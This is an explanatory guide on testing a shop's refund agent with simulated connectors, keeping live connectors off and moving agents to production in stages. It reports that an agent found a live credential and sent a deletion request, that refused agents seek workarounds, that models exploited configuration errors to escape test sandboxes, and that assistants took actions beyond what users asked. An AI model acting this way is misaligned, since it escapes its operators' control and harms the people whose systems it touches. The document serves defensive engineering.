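Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, all from cases where the full state of the code was available. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs. GPT-5.5 replaced it for the final turn, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

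The researchers gave the simulator four aids. It could read the original run, which let it repeat the reply to an identical call, adapt the reply to a similar one, and reproduce service outages. It had a copy of the codebase at the matching commit, including files the employee had not yet committed, and commands that needed no network could actually run there. It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations to see what a tool's output usually looks like. It also had read-only access to network services and connectors.

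To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When it had all four, the judge did so 49.5% of the time. Each aid that the researchers tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up. The researchers had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator was tested against a judge that had also been improved.

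The best possible score in this test is about 50%. If the two endings look equally real, the judge can only guess, and because their order is random, the judge will pick the simulated ending half the time. A score well above 50% would also be a bad sign, because it would mean the simulated endings looked more real than the real ones, perhaps because they were tidier.

An average near 50% doesn't rule out large errors. A simulator that always fooled the judge on half the runs and never on the other half would also score 50%. The two endings also came from different agents, so the judge was comparing GPT-5.4's behaviour with GPT-5.5's as well as comparing the tools. A judge built on the same model as the simulator may share its blind spots.

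The larger problem for connectors is that the judge read only the transcript. Suppose the simulated refund tool returns "refunded $40, reference 7731", just as the real tool would. The judge would see nothing wrong, even if the simulator had failed to record the refund. The error would show up in the transcript only if the agent checked the refund later. The EnvSimBench results suggest that such hidden errors are common when a model has to work out the state by itself.

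OpenAI's simulator avoids part of this problem because commands that actually run in the copied codebase change its files. Outside services are harder to simulate. With read-only access, the simulator can look up an existing support ticket but can't create one, so it has to make up the new ticket and keep later responses consistent with it for the rest of the run. The realism test doesn't measure how often it succeeds. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real internal runs, which is somewhat reassuring.

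Smaller companies will find the method hard to copy because three of the four aids depend on records or working systems that OpenAI had from earlier use. A shop about to launch its first refund agent has no earlier agent runs to give a simulator, though it may have logs of its employees using the same tools.

### A copy of the real software

Running the real software on a test machine avoids most of the guesswork about rules. The developer installs the shop's own order system, fills it with invented customers and orders, and points the agent's connector at it, so the replies come from the same code that runs in production. Google Testing Blog's *Testing on the Toilet* (2018) describes a version of this for ordinary tests, the "hermetic server", which the test starts on its own machine. Its drawback is that a real server takes time to start and answer.

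Copying the real system only works for software that the team can get a copy of. A shop can copy its order system but not the card network or a customer's inbox, so it needs another design for those. Some providers, such as Stripe, run a test version themselves.

The weak point of a simulated connector is its data. The tianpan.co blog post *Simulation Environments for Agent Testing* argues that test copies tend to be empty, filled with toy records or anonymised in ways that change what the agent reads. An agent may summarise a three-word customer note well and a three-paragraph one badly, even though both have the same format. Agents that share a test database also encounter each other's leftover records, and a large copy takes so long to reset that developers start skipping the tests. The post offers no measurements, but these are familiar problems with staging environments, and they affect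 agents more than conventional software because agents read the content of the records.

Even real software doesn't always produce the same output when rerun. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran the recorded commands of 94 coding agents, and 70 of the runs matched exactly. The others printed values that change between runs, and nearly all the first mismatches were in the printed output rather than the files. A model-written simulator typically has the opposite fault, producing the right text but the wrong state. For testing side effects, a copy with slightly different text is better than one with the wrong state.

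### Choosing a design for each tool

For teams with limited time, tianpan.co recommends building careful imitations of tools with irreversible effects, usually three to six tools, and simple stand-ins for tools that only read data.

Simulated tools that touch the same records need to share one state. For example, the refund agent's order lookup only reads data, but a refund changes what the lookup should return. A canned reply is fine for a tool whose answers no other tool can change, such as one that fetches the shop's returns policy.

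For the refund agent, a hand-coded backend for orders and payments and a plain log for email would make sense. A language model could play customers who write back, since the test only needs their replies to be plausible.

### Drift and contract tests

A simulated connector becomes inaccurate when the real service changes. If the payment provider renames the field "amount", for example, the simulated connector still accepts the old name, so the agent keeps passing its tests while every live refund fails. This kind of drift is at least easy to notice. LIMBO includes a renamed field among its faults, and the faults with a clear error message led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs.

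Changes that cause no error are worse. If the provider switches the unit for amounts from dollars to cents, a request for "40" refunds 40 cents instead of $40, and every check of names and formats still passes.

All five designs drift from the production systems they simulate, though at different speeds. Canned replies and recordings stay as they were on the day they were made. Stripe-mock follows Stripe's specification, which keeps its formats current but not its behaviour. A language model may reproduce an interface as it was before the model's training ended. A copy of the real software drifts whenever production is updated first.

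A contract test detects drift between a simulated service and the real one by sending both the same calls and comparing the results. *Contract Test* (2011), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends running these tests separately from the ordinary ones, on a schedule based on how often the outside service changes. Once a day is usually enough. A failure need not block the next release, but the team should then update the simulated connector and probably the code that uses the real one. The team can also give its contract tests to the provider to run before changing the service.

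For the refund agent, a contract test could create an order, refund $40, look the order up, try to refund it again and ask for an order that doesn't exist. PaperTiger works this way, running the same tests against both its imitation of Stripe and the real Stripe. The article on Fowler's site notes that a contract test often needs to compare only the format of a reply, because the data will differ. That is too lenient for payments because it would miss the change from dollars to cents, so the test should also check that the customer's refund comes to $40.

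Testing a write means carrying it out, so the real side of the comparison needs a safe place to write. The article advises using a test version of the outside service where one exists. If only a production version exists, the team should tell the provider and take extra care over what the tests do.

Contract tests written for ordinary software contain only the calls that a developer thought of, and an agent using the connector will eventually send others. A team can narrow this gap by collecting the unexpected calls that agents make in simulation and adding them to the contract tests.

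Contract tests also tend to ignore the tool's description, which a model reads but ordinary code does not. When Li removed the statements about delays and consistency from LIMBO's tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%, although the services had not changed. A contract test for an agent's connector should therefore compare the descriptions too, and a change in wording is a reason to rerun the simulations.

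## How production connectors are kept off by default

A request to refund order 1042 passes through several pieces of software between the model and the customer's bank, and a shop can stop it at any of them. The table lists six places to stop it, starting nearest the model. The last column assumes that the shop has also blocked the request at every later place.

| Where the shop stops the call | Who could open it by accident | What still stands if it fails |
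|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nobody has to, because the model can ignore it | The other five |
| Configuration flag | A colleague whose old setting overrides it | Tool list, credentials, network and provider |
| Agent's tool list | A developer who adds a group of tools or mislabels one | Credentials, network and provider |
| Credentials | A developer who leaves a live key on the machine | Network and provider |
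| Network route | An administrator who opens the address for another program | Provider |
| Payment provider's own rules | An account owner who relaxes an approval rule | Only backups and correction by hand |

### Instructions and flags

An instruction such as "never issue a real refund" makes a refund less likely but doesn't block one, because it is only text that the model reads. If the model writes the refund call anyway, the program around it runs the call like any other. If the instruction works in 999 out of 1,000 runs, a shop with 1,000 runs a month should expect about one forbidden refund a month. By contrast, Replit's separation of development and production databases applies regardless of what the agent has read. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this separation as standard for all new apps.

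Instructions are still worth writing, since they take little effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing them as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second is a claim about the environment, which is false if someone has misconfigured it.

A configuration flag is a setting that a program reads when it starts, such as "payments: simulated". It applies whether or not the model follows instructions, but people can change it without noticing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers an MCP server that lets agents read and edit those projects. A developer can list the permitted groups of tools in the start command or in an environment variable, a setting stored on the machine. If the two lists conflict, the server uses the one in the variable (GitHub, 2026). A developer who lists only a few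 groups in the command can therefore give the agent many more, because a colleague set the variable months earlier.

A flag is especially weak when a live credential is in the same environment, because the flag controls only the program that reads it. An agent that can run commands may find the credential and send the refund request itself, just as the PocketOS agent found one and sent a deletion request. The usual advice on storing credentials doesn't help much. GitHub suggests making a token file readable only by its owner's account, but a coding agent often runs under that account.

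### Tool lists and credentials

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes every tool that can write. In *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod started the server in this mode and asked it to create a project, and the server replied that no such tool existed. The server removes tools based on a label on each one. A tool with no label would be removed, but a write tool mislabeled as read-only would stay available, so the engineer recommends also giving the server a token with limited permissions.

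A tool list doesn't reliably show what a credential allows. GitHub now automatically trims the list to match the token's permissions, but not for every type of token, and the list can still include tools that the token can't use. An agent with a command line can also do things that aren't on any tool list.

Removing the credential is more effective and is probably the best place for a small shop to start. Stripe gives every new account a secret key, and it warns in *Restricted API keys* that any person or agent with that key can issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe recommends a restricted key for agents, on which every permission starts at "None" and the developer raises only the ones the agent needs. A refund agent that works with simulated connectors needs no live key.

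Developers often undo this default by accident when they copy a key or an app. A duplicated Stripe key starts with the original's permissions instead of none. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database's address and password, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit shut down the shared databases in June 2026.

Anthropic advises keeping keys outside the environment where the agent runs. For example, a relay program running elsewhere can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent can use the connector without being able to read the key.

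### Network routes and the receiving system

A blocked network route stops even an agent that has found a live key, because its request never reaches the payment provider. For tests of hacking skills, Anthropic recommends an environment with no internet access by default, except for the connection to the model itself. It gave this advice after a testing partner's environment went online by mistake. It had previously relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone allows it.

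A network rule doesn't restrict connectors that run on machines outside its reach, and many run in a vendor's cloud. Anthropic runs custom connectors for Claude from its own servers instead of the user's computer. It acknowledges that in Cowork, Claude's agent for office work, an organisation's network limits don't apply to connectors that use the Model Context Protocol. If a shop blocked its office computers from reaching its payment provider, an agent could still issue refunds through a connector hosted elsewhere.

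Network rules can't always separate test systems from live ones. For example, Stripe's MCP server uses the same address for both, and the permissions a user grants determine which accounts the agent can reach.

The payment provider is the last place to stop a refund, and the only one that every refund request must reach. Stripe's MCP server requires human confirmation before an agent creates a refund, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Administrators can also turn the server off for live accounts and leave it on for test ones. But the shop can use only the controls its provider offers, and those may not cover every request. Railway's undo period, for example, didn't cover the PocketOS agent's request.

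Blocking a production connector in several places is safer than blocking it in one only if the blocks fail separately. If two blocks each fail in one run out of 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both depend on the same configuration file, a missing file disables both, and the second block adds no protection. Credentials and provider rules make a good pair because a developer usually manages the credentials on the agent's machine, while an account owner manages the rules on the provider's website.

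### Routing a tool call

The shop also needs a rule for choosing between the live and simulated connectors. A router, a small program between the agent and its connectors, can apply one to each tool call:

1. Read the environment label, such as "test" or "production".
2. If the label is "production", look for an unexpired grant that covers this connector and this action.
3. If there is one, send the call through the live connector.
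4. Otherwise, use the simulated connector or refuse.

A grant is a recorded permission, such as "payments connector, refunds up to $50, until 5 p.m. on Friday, approved by the head of customer service". It has to name the action as well as the connector, and a tool's name may be too broad to identify the action. For example, Stripe's MCP server has one general tool for writing data, which can create a refund, cancel a subscription or delete a coupon. A router that approves this tool by name approves all three, so it has to check the arguments too.

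The expiry date stops forgotten grants from staying active. Stripe ends an agent's session 14 days after the user authorised it, even if the agent has renewed its access, and a person must then authorise it again. The router should check the date at every call, since a grant can expire during a run. If it expires between the refund and the email, the customer gets the refund but no email, and an employee needs to finish the task.

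All this assumes that the agent can't get around the router. The router should run outside the agent's sandbox and hold any live credentials itself. It should take the environment label from the machine's settings and never from anything the model writes.

### Simulated reply or refusal

The choice in step 4 can determine whether a shop deceives its customers. Suppose the grant for refunds expires at 5 p.m. on Friday, but the grant for emails lasts another week. At 5:10 a customer asks for $40 back. If the router silently falls back to the simulated connector, the agent receives a refund number and sends a real email saying the money is on its way. The customer gets no refund, and there is no error in the logs. At 30 refunds a day, about 60 more customers would get the same false promise over the weekend.

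If the router refuses instead, the agent receives an error and can tell the customer that an employee will handle the refund. The customer waits until Monday, but the shop has a list of the people it owes money.

An agent whose request is refused may look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic warns evaluators that this can happen when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and the PocketOS agent began looking for a workaround after a credential didn't match. The refusal message should therefore include a next step, such as passing the case to an employee. The shop should also include refusals in its simulated runs to see how the agent reacts.

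In a test, a simulated reply is usually better than a refusal, which often ends the run before the developer has learned much. A sensible rule is to use the simulated connector only when the label is exactly "test". The router should refuse if the label is missing or unfamiliar, or if it is "production" and there is no grant. It should never combine simulated refunds with live emails to customers. To prevent later confusion, the router can mark simulated calls in the log. A mark in the reply would show the model that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

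### Three faults in the refund agent's setup

If the shop moves the refund agent to a new machine and forgets to copy the configuration file, the router finds no label and refuses every call. The developer notices as soon as the agent can't look up an order. Engineers call this failing closed, because a fault leaves the connector off.

Some programs fail open instead, treating a missing setting as permission. GitHub's server loads a default set of tools if nobody specifies any tool groups, and that set includes tools for changing projects. Read-only mode applies only if someone turns it on, so losing the configuration file can bring the write tools back. The server does fail closed on a misspelled tool name, which stops it from starting.

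OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes similarly mixed settings for ChatGPT administrators. If the list of permitted email domains is empty, accounts from every domain can connect, but if an administrator explicitly empties the list of permitted Google shared drives, ChatGPT can't open any of them. A developer therefore has to look up what a blank setting does or, better, test it.

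A router could also treat development runs as live if its developer chose the wrong environment variable. This mistake is easy to make on Replit, where a development workspace can contain a variable named REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT with the value "production". That variable describes Replit's own platform and doesn't mean that the workspace uses the production database. Published apps have a different marker, REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT=1.

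If the shop's test machine is labeled "production", the router looks for a grant, finds none and refuses. This works only if each grant names the environment it covers. If the test and live machines shared one list of grants, the test machine would find the real grant, and only the lack of a live key would prevent a payment.

The opposite mistake, labeling the live machine "test", is harder to contain. The router then sends real customers' refunds to the simulated connector, and missing credentials and blocked routes don't help because they only prevent unwanted live calls. But Stripe's secret keys start with "sk_live_" or "sk_test_", so the router can check the key and exit at startup if it doesn't match the label.

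The third fault is a leftover live key. Suppose a developer put a live secret key on the test machine to investigate a complaint and forgot to remove it. The label is "test", so the router uses the simulated connector, and refunds made through the agent's tools are harmless. But an agent that can run commands may find the key and call Stripe directly, bypassing the router, the flag and the tool list.

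A blocked network route would still stop that request. So would an optional access policy that accepts the key only from the shop's live servers, and Stripe would then notify the shop of the attempt. Stripe automatically applies approval rules to keys marked for agents, but not to ordinary secret keys. Without any of these protections, the refund would probably go through.

Searching the test machine for "sk_live_" and "rk_live_" (the prefix of restricted live keys) takes seconds and would catch this key, but would miss keys from providers that don't label live keys as clearly.

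### Defaults in current products

Vendors differ considerably in what they leave on.

| Product | Setting before anyone changes it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Apps on |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set of apps on in new workspaces, most other new apps off |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Each connector off until an owner enables it |
| GitHub's MCP server | Common read and write tools on, read-only mode off |
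| Replit | Agent can read the production database but not change it |
| Stripe, restricted key | All permissions off |
| Stripe, secret key | All permissions on |
| Terraform | "Apply" lists the changes and waits for approval |
| Kubernetes | Commands take effect, dry run only on request |

"On" means less for ChatGPT and Claude than for the other products, because an administrator or a default setting makes the app available but members usually still have to connect their own accounts. Anthropic describes three gates: an owner adds the connector to the organisation, an owner includes it in a group's role, and the member connects an account. For some connectors, an owner can authorise access once for everyone, which removes the third gate. xAI's *Connector Management* likewise states that, on Grok business plans, an administrator must add a connector before anyone can use it.

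Defaults also change. An earlier version of OpenAI's page listed all apps on Enterprise and Edu plans as disabled by default. New workspaces now start with some apps enabled, but OpenAI left existing workspaces as they were. Two companies on the same plan can therefore have different settings that neither chose.

A connector can also become more powerful after an administrator approves it, because its maker can add tools. A payments connector that could only look up orders in March may be able to issue refunds by June. For many apps, OpenAI lets administrators choose whether new actions are on by default, on only if they read data, or off. Setting new actions to off doesn't change existing ones, so an administrator still has to turn off any that are unwanted.

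Claude's defaults are stricter for individual write actions than for the agent as a whole. Most organisations have Cowork on by default, and their members can by default use a mode that approves actions automatically. But a separate setting requires members to approve a connector's write tools for each task until an owner relaxes that setting. Cowork treats a tool as a write tool unless the connector labels it read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so members have to approve even lookups made through them.

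Replit's agent can't change the production database directly, but it can still affect it indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies those changes to production when the developer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for approval, so the last safeguard is the developer's review. If the agent has renamed a column and the developer doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the column's data is lost. The restriction also covers only the database that Replit manages, not an outside one that the developer may have connected instead.

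Stripe's defaults for agents are among the strictest, perhaps because mistakes on Stripe cost money directly. Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, which covers agents that manage a company's funds, by default requires a person to approve any movement of live money. Stripe also planned for its MCP server to stop accepting unrestricted secret keys after 30 November 2026, though a program can still use such a key to call Stripe without going through that server.

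Vendors have a commercial reason to leave more connectors on. In its course for administrators, Anthropic calls enabling a first connector "one of the higher-leverage moves in a rollout" because it can encourage early adoption, but it advises most organisations to start with read-only access.

### Dry runs

Tools for managing servers have long used dry runs, in which the real system reports what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, which sets up cloud servers from text files, has a "plan" command for this. Its "apply" command shows a plan and waits for the user to type "yes", unless the user has turned off this confirmation step.

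Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, carries out a command immediately unless the user adds a dry-run option. The feature has been available by default since version 1.13 (Kubernetes, 2019), but the user still has to request it every time. If a model included the option in 99 calls out of 100, the remaining call would make a real change. The router should therefore add the option itself.

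A dry run is safe only if none of the programs involved makes real changes. Companies can attach their own programs, called webhooks, to check or alter each Kubernetes request, and a webhook might write to another system. Its developer therefore has to declare that it has no side effects during a dry run. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, Kubernetes rejects the whole dry run if it would involve a webhook without dry-run support, because that webhook could make a real change.

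A successful dry run doesn't guarantee that the real command will work. According to Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes, the server fills in default settings and checks permissions, quotas and formats during a dry run, but saves nothing, starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. A command that refers to a missing file on an outside server could therefore pass the dry run and fail in live use.

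A dry-run refund would have the same weakness. The payment provider could confirm that $40 doesn't exceed the price of the lamp, but not that the customer's bank will accept the payment. Like a canned reply, the dry run would leave the order unchanged, so dry runs are better for checking a single command than for testing an agent over many steps.

### Checking that a connector is off

Any of these settings can be wrong, so the shop should test them. Before each run, a script can attempt a harmless outbound call that ought to fail. If the call succeeds, the script should stop the run and alert a person. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify their network settings before every evaluation.

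The test call has to be harmless even if it succeeds. If read-only mode had failed, Classmethod's test would have created a project, which is easy to delete. A $40 refund would be a poor test because it is not easy to reverse. The script can check the network by requesting a public page from an address that the agent shouldn't be able to reach, and it can check a credential by trying to read the live account's balance.

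If the agent is allowed to read live data, neither call shows whether refunds are off. To check this, the script can try to refund a payment number that doesn't exist. If the provider checks permissions first, a key without refund rights produces a permission error, and Stripe's error names the missing permission. An error saying that the payment doesn't exist would suggest that the key could have refunded a real one.

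If the script contains a misspelled address, the call fails every time and the connector appears to be off even when it is on. The script therefore needs a second call that should succeed, such as one to the same address from a machine with access. OpenAI similarly recommends testing a change to content restrictions by trying one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests.

The script must also run under the agent's own account and on its own machine. Anthropic points out that an owner who tests Claude's connector settings may not see what members see, because some limits apply only to members with custom roles. A test in a new session can also mislead, because Cowork reads its network settings when a session starts. If an administrator blocked an address during a session and tested it in a new one, the address would appear blocked, but the agent in the old session could still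 reach it.

If each check takes two seconds, checking 3,000 runs would add 100 minutes, or less if several run at once. A weekly check would take less time but could miss a key that somebody added on Tuesday and removed on Thursday.

A check before the run can't detect a route that opens during it. Anthropic has added a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

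The script also tests only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses before an evaluation. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic searched the records of its own recent evaluations, it found several configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised.

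## How an agent is moved from simulated to live systems

Once the live connectors are reliably off, the shop needs a procedure for turning them on. Companies usually do this in stages, each letting the agent affect only a little more of the real business. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one order for the stages, and *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes another for agents that diagnose and repair online services. The table adapts this staged approach to the refund agent.

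| Stage | New risk | What to show first | Who decides | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectors simulated | None for customers | Live connectors are off | Developer | Reset the simulation |
| Live reads, simulated writes | Leaks of customers' data, extra load on live systems | Clean simulated runs, including runs with faults | Owner of the data | Revoke the read-only credential |
| Shadow mode | Contact with real customers' messages, including hostile ones | Correct handling of real records | Head of customer service | Stop sending the agent messages |
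| Live writes with approval | Wrong actions that the reviewer approves | Proposals at least as good as employees' decisions | Head of customer service and owner of the payment account | Withdraw the grant, correct errors by hand |
| Canary release | Unreviewed mistakes that affect a few customers | Few bad proposals, judged by reviewers who catch planted errors | The same two people | Send the requests back to employees |
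| General use | Unreviewed mistakes at full volume | A canary release that met targets set in advance | Senior manager | Return to an earlier stage |

In shadow mode, the agent receives live requests and proposes actions, which the software records but does not carry out. In a canary release, the agent handles a small share of live requests by itself.

*Deployment*, a community wiki on running agents, recommends that a named person sign off on each stage. The approvers in the table are only a suggestion for a mid-sized organization, and in hospitals or power companies, sector rules may determine who signs off. But it seems wise for someone other than the developer to approve every stage after the first, because a developer who has worked on an agent for months will want it to launch.

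Few published agents have reached the later stages of release. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems for running online services and found that 14 only advise people and six only investigate. The other two can make changes, but neither has a controlled comparison of its results in production. The case for staged release therefore rests more on experience with ordinary software than on measurements of agents.

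### One action at a time

The shop doesn't have to move the whole agent at once. Since each grant names a connector and an action, every action can be at its own stage. After three months, the refund agent might look like this:

| Action | Stage | Reason it isn't further along |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | General use | |
| Email a customer to ask for a photo of the damage | Canary release | New |
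| Refund up to $50 | Live with approval | Too few live cases so far |
| Email a customer to confirm a refund | Live with approval | Must not get ahead of the refund itself |
| Refund over $50 | Shadow mode | Rare, so evidence builds up slowly |

Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Frequency matters because a shop can learn very little about an action that occurs twice a month. They also expect that agents with more authority will hold many narrow permissions instead of one broad one.

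Some actions may always need human approval. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 33 classes. Taneja and Weber's software never lets 13 of these run unattended, including destructive commands and access to credentials. They reason that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. They work for a company that makes such software, but a shop could apply the same rule to actions such as refunds over $1,000 without buying anything.

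### What a clean set of test runs shows

Suppose the agent completes 300 simulated runs without a serious mistake. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The general formula comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n for large n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces this "rule of three" to statistical papers from the early 1980s. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect.

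At 10,000 live sessions a day, a 1% bound on the failure rate allows up to 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

Taneja and Weber criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They calculate that a team needs 59 clean runs to rule out a rate above 5%, and 149 to rule out a rate above 2%.

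Their own system, however, resets the count to zero after each rejected action and lets the agent try again, so an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually reach 59 clean runs, after 392 approvals on average. The same problem arises when a developer keeps adjusting the prompt and retesting until a set of 300 runs comes out clean. The 95% confidence level applies only to a single attempt with a fixed number of runs.

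If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. A developer who fixes the fault and reruns only the failed case can't claim 1% again, because the other 299 runs tested a different version of the agent.

All these figures also depend on the assumptions that the simulated runs resemble live ones and are independent, and that the checks catch every failure. The next table shows how much the bound can change if one of these assumptions is wrong.

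| What is wrong with the 300 clean runs | Upper bound on the live failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 100 |
| Checks catch only half of all failures | 2% | 200 |
| 2% of live sessions are unlike anything simulated | 3% | 300 |
| Live failure rate may be five times the simulated one | 5% | 500 |
| 30 complaints, each run ten times with the same outcome | 10% | 1,000 |

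If the simulated rate is at most 3/n and the live rate is at most k times the simulated rate, the live rate is at most 3k/n. The shop therefore needs k times as many clean runs for the same assurance, or five times as many if k is 5. It can't determine k from the simulation. OpenAI has estimated the error in its forecasts by comparing them with what its models later did in live use, but a shop launching its first agent has no earlier launch to compare.

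Repeated runs of the same complaint give less information than runs of different complaints. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on the same complaint, running 30 complaints ten times each gives no more information than running each one once, so n is 30 instead of 300. Real agents vary between runs, so the true bound is between 1% and 10%.

What is checked in each test run matters as much as the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The LIMBO results showed that checking only the refund agent's final message would miss most double payments.

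More runs don't help with situations that the developer never simulated. Suppose 2% of live customers write about orders paid partly with a gift card, and the simulated shop has no gift cards. The agent could fail on all of them, so even three million clean runs would leave a possible failure rate of 2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) likewise treats a large enough sample and inputs that represent real use as separate requirements for safety tests of AI models. The shop can meet the second requirement only by looking at real requests, which is the main reason for the next two stages.

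### Live reads and shadow mode

With live reads and simulated writes, the developer still chooses the requests, but the agent looks up real orders. This shows whether the invented records were too tidy. If the agent fails on 2% of requests with invented records and 4% of the same requests with real records, the shop has a rough first estimate of k. The estimate covers only the difference in records, because the customers are still invented.

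In shadow mode, employees still answer every real customer message, while the agent receives a copy and proposes its own reply and refund. A shop with 300 requests a day can collect 300 proposals a day without risking a wrong payment by the agent. If the agent and the employee disagree on 10% of them, a second employee has 30 cases a day to judge, and some of those will be the first employee's mistakes. The cases where they agree also need spot checks, since both may be following an outdated returns policy.

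Shadow mode is a good test of an agent's single decisions but a poor test of whole conversations, because it can't show how customers would respond to the agent. Suppose the agent proposes a $20 partial refund for a scratched lamp and the employee pays the full $40. The customer's next message thanks the employee for the $40, so nobody learns whether the customer would have accepted $20 or argued. In a long conversation, the software therefore has to give the agent the employee's actual replies and have it propose only the next step.

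*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in clinical software, and *Deployment* warns that teams who skip it have exposed users to poor output from untested versions. Neither measures the benefit. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested software upgrades on a simulated robot arm and found that 40% of the faults introduced by new versions were invisible in sandbox tests but appeared in shadow mode. Because the arm was simulated, this result shows the value of running a second kind of test more than the value of live data.

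### Live writes that a person approves

At this stage the agent prepares a refund, the software pauses, and an employee approves or rejects it. The shop relies on the employee to notice mistakes, but experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. In each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

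Anthropic sells that automated check, and the testers had nothing to lose in a practice environment. An employee who has to explain a missing $400 may well be more careful. But the decline over a session is harder to attribute to the setting, since the testers had nothing at stake at the beginning either. Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, but this proves little by itself because most requests are probably fine.

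*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the refund agent's work. People from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of those seven actions and 94% of the actions the task required. About a third let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

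The 40% includes a phone call to the airport that 88% approved and many people would consider helpful. Without that call, the figure is 32%. Fatigue can't explain much of it with only 18 requests, so some people evidently approve unrequested actions because they look reasonable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that 36 people supervising a coding agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

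Reports from actual use suggest that people also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time.

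A high volume of requests makes this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500, and argues that the second case has more oversight but a worse outcome. A shop would need seven full-time reviewers to handle 10,000 approvals a day at 20 seconds each. If the agent made 100 mistakes a day and the reviewers caught 13.6% of them, about 86 would still reach customers.

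The most promising remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests deciding which actions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which need none. For the refund agent, that could mean approving refunds beforehand, checking a daily sample of emails afterwards and leaving order lookups unreviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests tracking how many approvals each reviewer handles per hour and how many planted errors they catch. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors may still miss up to 14% of real ones, by the same statistics that apply to test runs.

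Better approval requests should help too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant fact may also lie outside the action. "Refund $40 on order 1042" looks harmless unless the employee can see that the same customer received $40 for the same lamp yesterday.

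People could also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with safety.

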